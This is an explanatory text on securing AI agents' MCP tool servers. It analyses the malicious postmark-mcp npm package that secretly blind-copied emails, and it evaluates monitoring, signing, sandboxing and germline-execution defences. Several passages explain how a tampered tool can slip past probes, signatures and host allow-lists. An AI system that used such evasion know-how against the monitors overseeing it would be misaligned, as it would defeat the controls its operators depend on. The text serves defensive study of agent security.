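Companies use Postmark to send automated emails, such as password resets and receipts. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing a tool server on GitHub that lets agents send email through Postmark. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) reports that another developer copied the code and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its server on npm before the incident.

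The copy worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code, which sent a blind copy of each email to the developer. The security company Koi found the change when its package-screening software flagged the new version and its researchers read the code. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Existing installations kept working and kept sending the blind copies.

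The postmark-mcp package turned malicious about two days after version 1.0.0, although Koi warns that a tool can earn trust for months first. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Koi published its findings on 25 September. A day later OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the package as malicious from version 1.0.16.

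The number of victims is unknown. Koi estimated 300 organisations by guessing that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. At 10 to 50 emails per organisation a day, that would mean 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. The true number of organisations could be far below 300, because one organisation may download a package many times. The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads, including the clean versions. Emails sent through the package's separate template tool were probably not stolen, because in the version 1.0.18 code that Snyk published, the extra line is only in the tool for ordinary emails. Koi, however, describes the theft of every email.

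### What each check would have found

After sending an email, the tool returned a confirmation with the message's ID, recipient and subject. The blind copy affected none of these.

| Check | Alarm? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the definition | No | The new line was in the code, which the definition doesn't include |
| Output schema | No | The tool had no output schema, and its response kept the same form |
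| Canary inputs | No | The response to a repeated email differed only in its message ID, as it always had |
| Cross-context comparison | No | The code treated every caller the same |
| Profile of live calls | No | Responses had their usual content |

Checking the version number the server reported would not have revealed the change either, because the code of version 1.0.18 still gave it as 1.0.0.

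A canary email to one of the company's own mailboxes would have looked normal, because recipients cannot see blind copies. Timing probably would not have revealed the blind copy either, because the tool requested it in the same call to Postmark as the email itself.

The email service's records contained the evidence, and Postmark advised users to check their email logs. A company could automate this by comparing the recipients its agents requested with those in the log. The same approach works for other tools that act on an account the company controls, such as a calendar or a code repository, but not for `convert`, which doesn't act on any account.

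### What ProbeID verifies

Chen and colleagues define a tool's behavioural identity as agreement between its observable responses to probes and the reference recorded at approval. They state that behavioural identity is distinct from the endpoint's identity and that cryptography could not confirm behavioural identity.

The definition is narrow because ProbeID calculates a tool's distance from the reference using what it can observe, so a leaking copy that gives the same responses as the original is at the same distance. The margin g between the two is then zero, and the formula for the number of probes, which divides by g², has no finite answer. ProbeID would find a tie and abstain if both were candidates, but would accept the copy if it had replaced the original.

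A monitor can solve this problem by observing more of the tool's behaviour than its response, but not by adding probes. ProbeID's distance already accounts for changes in a tool's stored state when a sandbox makes them visible. A monitor could do the same for network connections and opened files by recording them for each canary input at approval and comparing them at later checks.

### Recording connections and files

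An organisation that runs a server itself can use a sandbox to log the server's network connections and the files it opens, as MCPShield does. If `convert` normally contacts only its exchange-rate provider, a connection to a second host is a clear change, even if the answer is still 95.

A log of network destinations would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because it sent the blind copies through Postmark's own service. The monitor would also have had to record the contents of the requests, which it could do in a test by connecting the tool to a stand-in for Postmark that saves whatever it receives. The first test email would then have revealed the extra recipient.

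*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi et al., 2026) tested a list of permitted hosts against 91 working variants of a note-reading tool that leaked data, all generated by a language model. The list stopped all 71 variants that sent the data to an attacker's host, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted host. The researchers chose which kinds of variant to generate, so these proportions do not show how common each kind is in practice.

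Sandbox tests also show only what the code does during the test. In a separate set of 52 releases with hidden code, a trial of three calls with decoy data flagged 28. Logging should therefore continue while the agent uses the server for real work.

### Comparing one release with the next

The developer did not disguise the change to postmark-mcp, and it was easy to see in the code. Snyk compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and found only one notable difference, a line containing an unfamiliar email address. A reviewer would have had to compare the npm packages, though, because the genuine code on GitHub never contained the line.

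Reading every release takes time, and this developer published more than 15 in about two days. An organisation that waited two weeks before installing any new release would have avoided the malicious version without reading anything, since Koi exposed it after eight days. But waiting delays security fixes, so urgent ones need an exception.

Automated scanning is a weak substitute for comparing releases. After Aun and colleagues disguised the code of their 52 releases, a scan for suspicious patterns flagged only one. A comparison would at least show that something had changed, although a reviewer might not understand the disguised code. The comparison should include the code of the server's dependencies, because one of the 52 releases differed from its clean version only in a dependency, and dependencies can also change without a new server release.

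### Signatures and attestation

Publishers can sign whole packages as well as tool definitions. A client that expected Postmark's signature would have rejected the npm package from the start. But for a user who trusted the impostor, the signature on version 1.0.16 would have been as valid as the one on version 1.0.15.

*ETDI* illustrates rug pulls with a wallpaper tool. Weeks after the user approves it, the provider rewrites the tool's code to upload financial documents but keeps the same name and version number. The signed definition and the technical contract can stay the same, so *ETDI* would not require a new approval. The signed definition also lists the tool's permissions, but this list would protect the documents only if something on the user's machine blocked access to anything not listed.

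The identity check in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* also works for remote servers. The server's signed statement specifies the most sensitive data it may handle, and before the first call the client confirms that this level is high enough. The client also keeps its own list of permitted tools for each server. In the paper's main example, an agent may search a Gmail account and draft messages, but the client blocks any call to a tool that deletes messages.

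Such a list would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because an agent that sends email needs a sending tool, and that tool was the one leaking.

### Marked data

Canary tokens, such as a unique web address or a fake password, can also reveal a leak. A company could put one in a test email and send it through the tool to a mailbox that nobody opens. If somebody visits the address or tries the password, the email has probably leaked. Each server should get its own token so that the company can tell which one was the source.

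To measure leaks in their experiments, Aun and colleagues put a new random string in each protected item, recorded everything that reached five test destinations, and searched the records for the strings, including in several encodings. A company cannot search a thief's mailbox this way, so it learns of a leak only if the thief uses a planted token. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence that a server is not leaking data. Some email systems can also cause false alarms by automatically opening links to check them for malware.

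Tokens also need an input that can hold them. An email or a document can contain a web address, but `convert` receives only an amount, two currencies and a date. A thief could use a stolen amount without setting off any alarm.

### Limiting what a tool can disclose

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* proposes germline execution, a way to prevent leaks without first detecting the hidden code. The user's organisation labels its data and decides which labels each destination may see. At each call, a trusted program starts copies of the tool from a process that has never held user data. Destinations with different permissions get separate copies. Each copy receives only the data that its destinations may see, so hidden code may still run but has no forbidden data to send. The trusted program sends all requests itself and then discards the copies.

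The tools used to test the method carried valid signatures and did their advertised jobs, but also contained hidden code. Each set-up faced the same 51 attacks three times, for a total of 153 runs per set-up.

| Set-up | Runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| Valid signature from a trusted publisher | 74.5% |
| Signature, plus labels on the tool's results | 70.6% |
| Signature and labels, plus limits on files and destinations | 33.3% |
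| All of these, plus a new process for each call | 9.8% |
| Germline execution with all of a call's data in one copy | 5.9% |
| Full germline execution | 0% |

The 5.9% comes from an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to measure that part's contribution. This one removed the separation of data by destination, and leaks returned.

The method was also compared with MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source program from Meta that restricts which files and hosts a tool can reach. With its strongest controls on, MCPGuard-Dynamic blocked every direct transfer to a forbidden host. But one signed tool leaked data through a permitted host in every trial, under all seven configurations. The same tool leaked nothing detectable under germline execution.

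The result of zero covers only leaks that the researchers' search could recognise, in attacks they designed themselves. They support it with a proof that requests sent to a destination cannot depend on data the destination is not allowed to see, whatever the tool's code does. The proof assumes that the isolation works and the labels are right, and it does not cover leaks through the timing of requests. Ordinary tools kept working, and in 780 calls to four official servers the results matched those of unprotected copies, except for the time of day on a clock tool. Median call times rose from between 1 and 18 milliseconds to between 39 and 110.

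Germline execution would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp. Postmark had to receive each email in order to deliver it, so the request contained only data that Postmark was allowed to see. The harm came from an extra instruction to a permitted service, and germline execution leaves harmful instructions of that kind to other controls. Comparing the releases or checking the email log would have exposed the extra instruction.

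### Servers that the user does not host

Most of these methods depend on access to the machine or the code.

| Method | Server the user runs | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Logging connections and files | Possible | Not possible |
| Comparing releases | Possible | Only if the operator publishes the code, and the client cannot confirm that this code is running |
| Signatures and attestation | Possible | Possible, but they don't cover what the code does |
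| Marked data | Possible | Possible |
| Logs of the service that the tool acts on | Possible if the user can read them | Possible if the user can read them |
| Germline execution | Possible | Not possible, though the client can limit what it sends |

For remote tools, Aun and colleagues instead restrict what an agent may do with a response. They assume the response could contain anything the server is allowed to see, since the server may have kept data from earlier calls. In their test, this restriction prevented two leaks to a public destination. It also blocked three public posts based on an honest tool's responses, while ordinary labels blocked one.

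That rule applies only on the user's side. Once a remote operator has received an email or document, the client cannot stop the operator from passing it on. The reliable protection is to decide beforehand which data each remote server may receive, and to send nothing else.

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on MCP systems by who could stop them earliest. It finds that existing defences concentrate on the tools and leave gaps in the host application, the network connection and the supply chain, which includes package registries. The postmark-mcp package was distributed through a public registry, where Koi could read the code. The operator of a remote server can make the same one-line change on its own machine, where no outside researcher would see it.

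## Choosing what to check and acting on an alarm

Probes use up calls and alarms take up people's time. An organisation with dozens of tool servers therefore has to decide which to check, how often, and what to do when a response changes.

### Which servers to check

One option is to concentrate checks on servers that have changed before. In a study published in August 2026, Bharti tested this on 120 snapshots of the public MCP registry, which covered 19,099 servers over 89 days. Among the 18,748 servers with at least ten comparisons between snapshots, three quarters had no changes to their registry entry, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

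Bharti ranked the servers by how often they had changed in the first 44 or 60 days, then checked which ones changed afterwards. The top 5% of the ranking included 26% to 29% of the servers whose entries later changed in any way. For changes to the description, which is the text a registry scanner reads, the top 5% included only about 20%. Both figures leave out servers that joined the registry after the ranking. When those servers are counted, the top 5% included only about 10% of the servers whose descriptions changed.

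The concentration figure counts changes, but the re-auditing figures count servers, so a server that changes 50 times adds 50 to the first count and one to the second. Past changes help to predict future ones. Of the servers whose description changed in the first half of the period, 13.8% changed it again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. But in the ranking test, only 5% of servers had an earlier description change. Among 1,000 servers at these rates, about 7 of the 50 with an earlier change would change their description again, and about 27 of the other 950 would change theirs. Checking all 50 would therefore find about 7 of the 34 servers that change, or about 20%.

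Extending the list of suspects beyond the top 5% adds little, because the remaining servers have no history to rank them by. The ranking also misses new servers, which change the most. In a group that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, entries changed 20.2 times per 1,000 server-days in the first week and 6.9 times in the tenth.

Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and sweeping the whole registry regularly to cover new arrivals and rare changes. Rechecking after hash changes would take about 39 checks a day. A weekly sweep would add about 2,700 a day, and a monthly one about 630.

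These figures concern descriptions of at most 100 characters, but the same two-part schedule makes sense for tool behaviour. A monitor can replay a tool's whole probe bank after any visible event, such as a reinstall, a changed definition or a new version number. It can also send a few probes to every tool at fixed intervals. These regular probes matter more here than in the registry, because a tool's answers can change without any visible event.

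Web crawlers face a similar problem in keeping copies of many pages up to date with a limited number of visits. According to *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020), the best schedule neither visits every page equally often nor visits pages in proportion to how often they change. It may even skip pages that change too often, since a new copy would soon be out of date. Replaying old responses from a live weather tool is wasteful for the same reason. But a monitor, unlike a crawler, has to prevent harm, so a constantly changing tool that handles money still needs some other check.

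### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose a monitor checks a tool at intervals of length T, and a change is equally likely to happen at any moment. The next check comes T/2 later on average. If each check has a probability p of detecting the change, the monitor needs 1/p checks on average, which adds 1/p − 1 further intervals. The average exposure, the time between the change and its detection, is therefore

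T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

Twenty random probes have a 64% chance of detecting a change that affects 5% of inputs. With one such check a day, such a change goes undetected for about 25 hours on average. The 25-hour average assumes new random probes for each check, because resending the same ones adds no further chance of detection.

The monitor can also spread its 20 daily probes evenly, sending one every 72 minutes.

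| Inputs affected | Average exposure, 20 probes once a day | Average exposure, one probe every 72 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 hours | 36 minutes |
| 50% | 12 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 5% | 25 hours | 23 hours |
| 1% | 5 days | 5 days |

Spreading the probes out greatly shortens the time that broad changes go undetected, and it requires no extra probes for a steady tool. A noisy tool still needs batches, because the monitor must average many responses to detect a change.

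A rare change takes longer to find, but it also affects fewer real calls, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls a day to a tool that receives 20 evenly spread probes a day, and the agent's inputs resemble the probes. The agent will receive between five and ten wrong answers on average before a probe detects the change, whether the change affects every input or one in a thousand. To halve that number, the organisation has to double the number of probes.

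### Checking before a sensitive call

Five wrong answers may be tolerable for a search tool but not for a payment tool. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) describes a good crawler as one that refreshes a page between each change and the next request for it. A monitor can meet this standard for sensitive calls by checking the tool immediately before each one, regardless of when the tool changed.

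A check has to happen very shortly before the call it protects. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a remote server's operator supplies evidence of which software is running. A verifier examines the evidence, and the client receives a short-lived permission for a particular call. A gate on the operator's side checks the permission just before the tool runs. In simulated attacks that exploited the delay between the check and the call, the system blocked every attack when it accepted evidence up to 50 milliseconds old, 60% when the limit was 500 milliseconds, and none when it was five seconds. These times depend on the delays in the simulation, but they show why a check at connection cannot protect a call made an hour later.

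ACLE-MCP needs the operator's cooperation, and it verifies the software rather than the answers. A monitor that uses probes can still adopt ACLE-MCP's risk levels. Low-risk reads need no extra check, medium-risk calls can rely on a recent one, and high-risk calls need a new one. If the risk is unclear, the system may only raise the level.

Checking before every call would be too slow for some remote tools, where a full ProbeID check takes minutes, though sequential tests reduce this time.

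### How many alarms are real

Suppose an organisation monitors 50 tools with 20 probes a day each, and every probe has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The monitor sends 1,000 probes a day and raises one false alarm a day on average. If a harmful change happens once a month and the monitor catches it, that alarm will be one of about 31 that month.

Monitoring live calls produces many more false alarms, because the monitor judges every response and very few are corrupt. Let r be the share of responses that are corrupt, d the share of those that the detector catches, and a the share of clean responses that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

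rd / (rd + (1 − r)a).

Suppose one response in 1,000 is corrupt and the detector catches 60% of the corrupt responses. It also flags 7.7% of clean responses, as SHIELD did in the tests by Rostamzadeh and colleagues. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 are corrupt and the detector flags 60 of them. It also flags 7,692 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 60 of the 7,752 alarms, or 0.8%, are real.

Catching more of the corrupt responses would barely help, because even a detector that caught all 100 would raise the share of real alarms only to 1.3%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than 0.06% of clean responses. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

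Published test results can hide how often a detector would raise false alarms in normal use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of programs that look for signs of attack in records of agents' behaviour. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, probably far more than in normal use. One detector that the researchers trained scored an attacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time, but when 2% of sessions contained attacks, it raised about 12 false alarms for every real one. Real alarms made up 7.6% of the total, and this share varied between 3.9% and 11.7% depending on how many harmless sessions looked suspicious.

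Detectors trained on one of the study's two benchmarks did no better than chance on the other. An organisation should therefore measure a detector's false alarms on its own traffic before letting it block calls.

A noisy detector can still help choose which responses to check again. Suppose a second check, such as a query to another exchange-rate supplier, confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones. That would reduce the 7,752 alarms to 54 real ones and about 77 false ones, few enough for a person to read.

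### Finding the cause

The easiest response to an alarm is to repeat the probe. If false alarms come from independent random noise, the probability of two in a row is one in a million, or about once in three years at 1,000 probes a day. Several repeats are better than one, because a mixture of old and new answers suggests a staged rollout. If the old answer returns, the monitor should keep a record of the new one, since the server may have misbehaved only briefly.

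The monitor should next send the probe from another context. If only one account or region gets the new answer, the server may be treating callers differently. The cause may also be on the monitor's own machine, as when a renamed folder changed a file tool's output in the eleven-week study.

If every context gets the new answer, someone should compare the current release, packages and definitions with those recorded at approval. If a documented change explains the new answer, that may be enough to resolve the alarm. An unexplained change is more suspicious, particularly if it affects money, recipients or permissions.

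Some alarms will come from ordinary faults. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* classifies 833 faults, 58% of which fall into three categories: tools, data and schemas, and state and configuration. One server returned source code with a single character on each line. Another returned nothing for certain addresses containing underscores, although it held matching content. The study proposes its 27 subcategories as a checklist for diagnosis. It covers only faults that developers discussed publicly on GitHub, so it can't be used to estimate what share of alarms will come from faults. Ordinary faults can also cause harm, since an agent that receives an empty result may tell the user that no record exists.

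An alarm should stay open if the server disappears during the investigation. Nine of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated as critically insecure were unreachable three days later, but such a server can return at another address with the same weakness. In Bharti's snapshots, servers vanished from the registry and came back 778 times, and in 43 of those cases the entry had changed.

### Block, limit or accept

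An organisation should block a tool if its answers are harmful, or if nobody can explain a change in a tool that handles money or private data. In less serious cases, the organisation can limit the tool to small amounts or require a person to approve each call. It can accept the new behaviour if the change has a harmless explanation.

The Trail of Bits wrapper blocks only the affected tool when a tool's description changes, but blocks the whole server when the server's general instructions change. It can also quarantine a suspicious response until the user has read and released it. When the evidence points to a dishonest operator, blocking one tool is not enough, because the same operator controls the server's other tools.

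Trail of Bits warns that users who face frequent alarms may miss real attacks or switch the protection off. It recommends that security engineers review changes centrally if servers change often.

Accepting a change means recording a new reference, which can take many calls. Chen and colleagues made 76,174 calls to record the probe banks for four servers, and the same number again to measure self-distance under exact equality. After a small update, a reviewer can replace only the entries that changed if the monitor has replayed the whole bank. Harmless updates will often require updating the reference, since even a reworded error message can make ProbeID refuse a tool.

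The organisation should also keep the original reference, because a series of small accepted changes can add up to a large one. Every reference needs a date, a version number and a hash of the definition. Bharti found that 747 of the 18,543 judgements in a scanner's database, or 4%, applied to descriptions no longer in the registry. About half of these were out of date from the start, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry.

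### Failing closed or open

Sometimes a check produces no result, for example because the probes time out. A monitor that fails closed blocks the agent's call until a check succeeds, while one that fails open lets the call through. Failing open allows a malicious server to avoid a check by not answering the probes. Failing closed means a fault in the monitor can stop every agent that depends on it.

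The same choice arises when an alarm is uncertain, and it should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. In the example with 60 real alarms and 7,692 false ones, blocking every flagged response is worthwhile only if using a corrupt response does more than about 128 times as much harm as refusing a clean one. That may be true for a large payment but is unlikely for a weather forecast.

The monitor should therefore fail closed for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse. For low-risk reads, it can fail open, log the missed check and repeat it later. Evidence for this division is limited. Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested blocking only on tasks that retrieve information, so their results do not show how much blocking would help with irreversible actions.

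### Wrong values in successful tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of blocking on 16 benchmark tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. An agent based on the language model Qwen2.5-32B attempted the tasks with original and altered servers, with and without ProbeID. The researchers then repeated each call on the original server to check for wrong values, and called a task tainted if the agent had received at least one.

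| Servers | ProbeID | Wrong responses among calls they could check | Calls refused | Tainted tasks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 0 of 1,388 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 100% |
| Original | On | 0 of 1,347 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 100% |
| Altered | Off | 93 of 1,476 | 0 | 15 of 16 | 100% |
| Altered | On | 20 of 1,159 | 102 | 9 of 16 | 100% |

ProbeID did not refuse any calls to the original servers, and it cut the rate of wrong responses from 6.3% to 1.7%. The remaining wrong responses all came from the two tools that no probe could reach. The counts of tainted tasks were the same in all three runs of the trial. But 16 tasks is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the share of tasks that ProbeID protected runs from 12.5% to 62.5%.

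Each check used up to 512 probes, for a total of 126,428 probe calls with the altered servers. Using exact equality with at most 32 probes per check reduced this to 8,412 calls and left 22 wrong responses and eight tainted tasks. The researchers chose these settings after seeing earlier results, so the saving needs to be confirmed on new tasks.

The task success rate was 100% in every case, so it did not reveal the 93 wrong responses. A second score, from a language model that rated how completely the agent had done each task, did not reveal them either. Without ProbeID, this score averaged 7.75 out of 10 with the original servers and 7.89 with the altered ones. The researchers did not establish how many of the agent's final answers were wrong, and some wrong values may not have affected those answers.

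The success rate was also insensitive to blocking. In one task, the benchmark recorded a success even though ProbeID refused all seven of the agent's calls to the altered servers, so the unchanged rate is weak evidence that blocking does no harm. To measure both effects, an organisation should resend a sample of real calls to a trusted copy of the server or a second supplier, count the wrong values, and have someone read the agent's final answers in tasks where the monitor refused a call.
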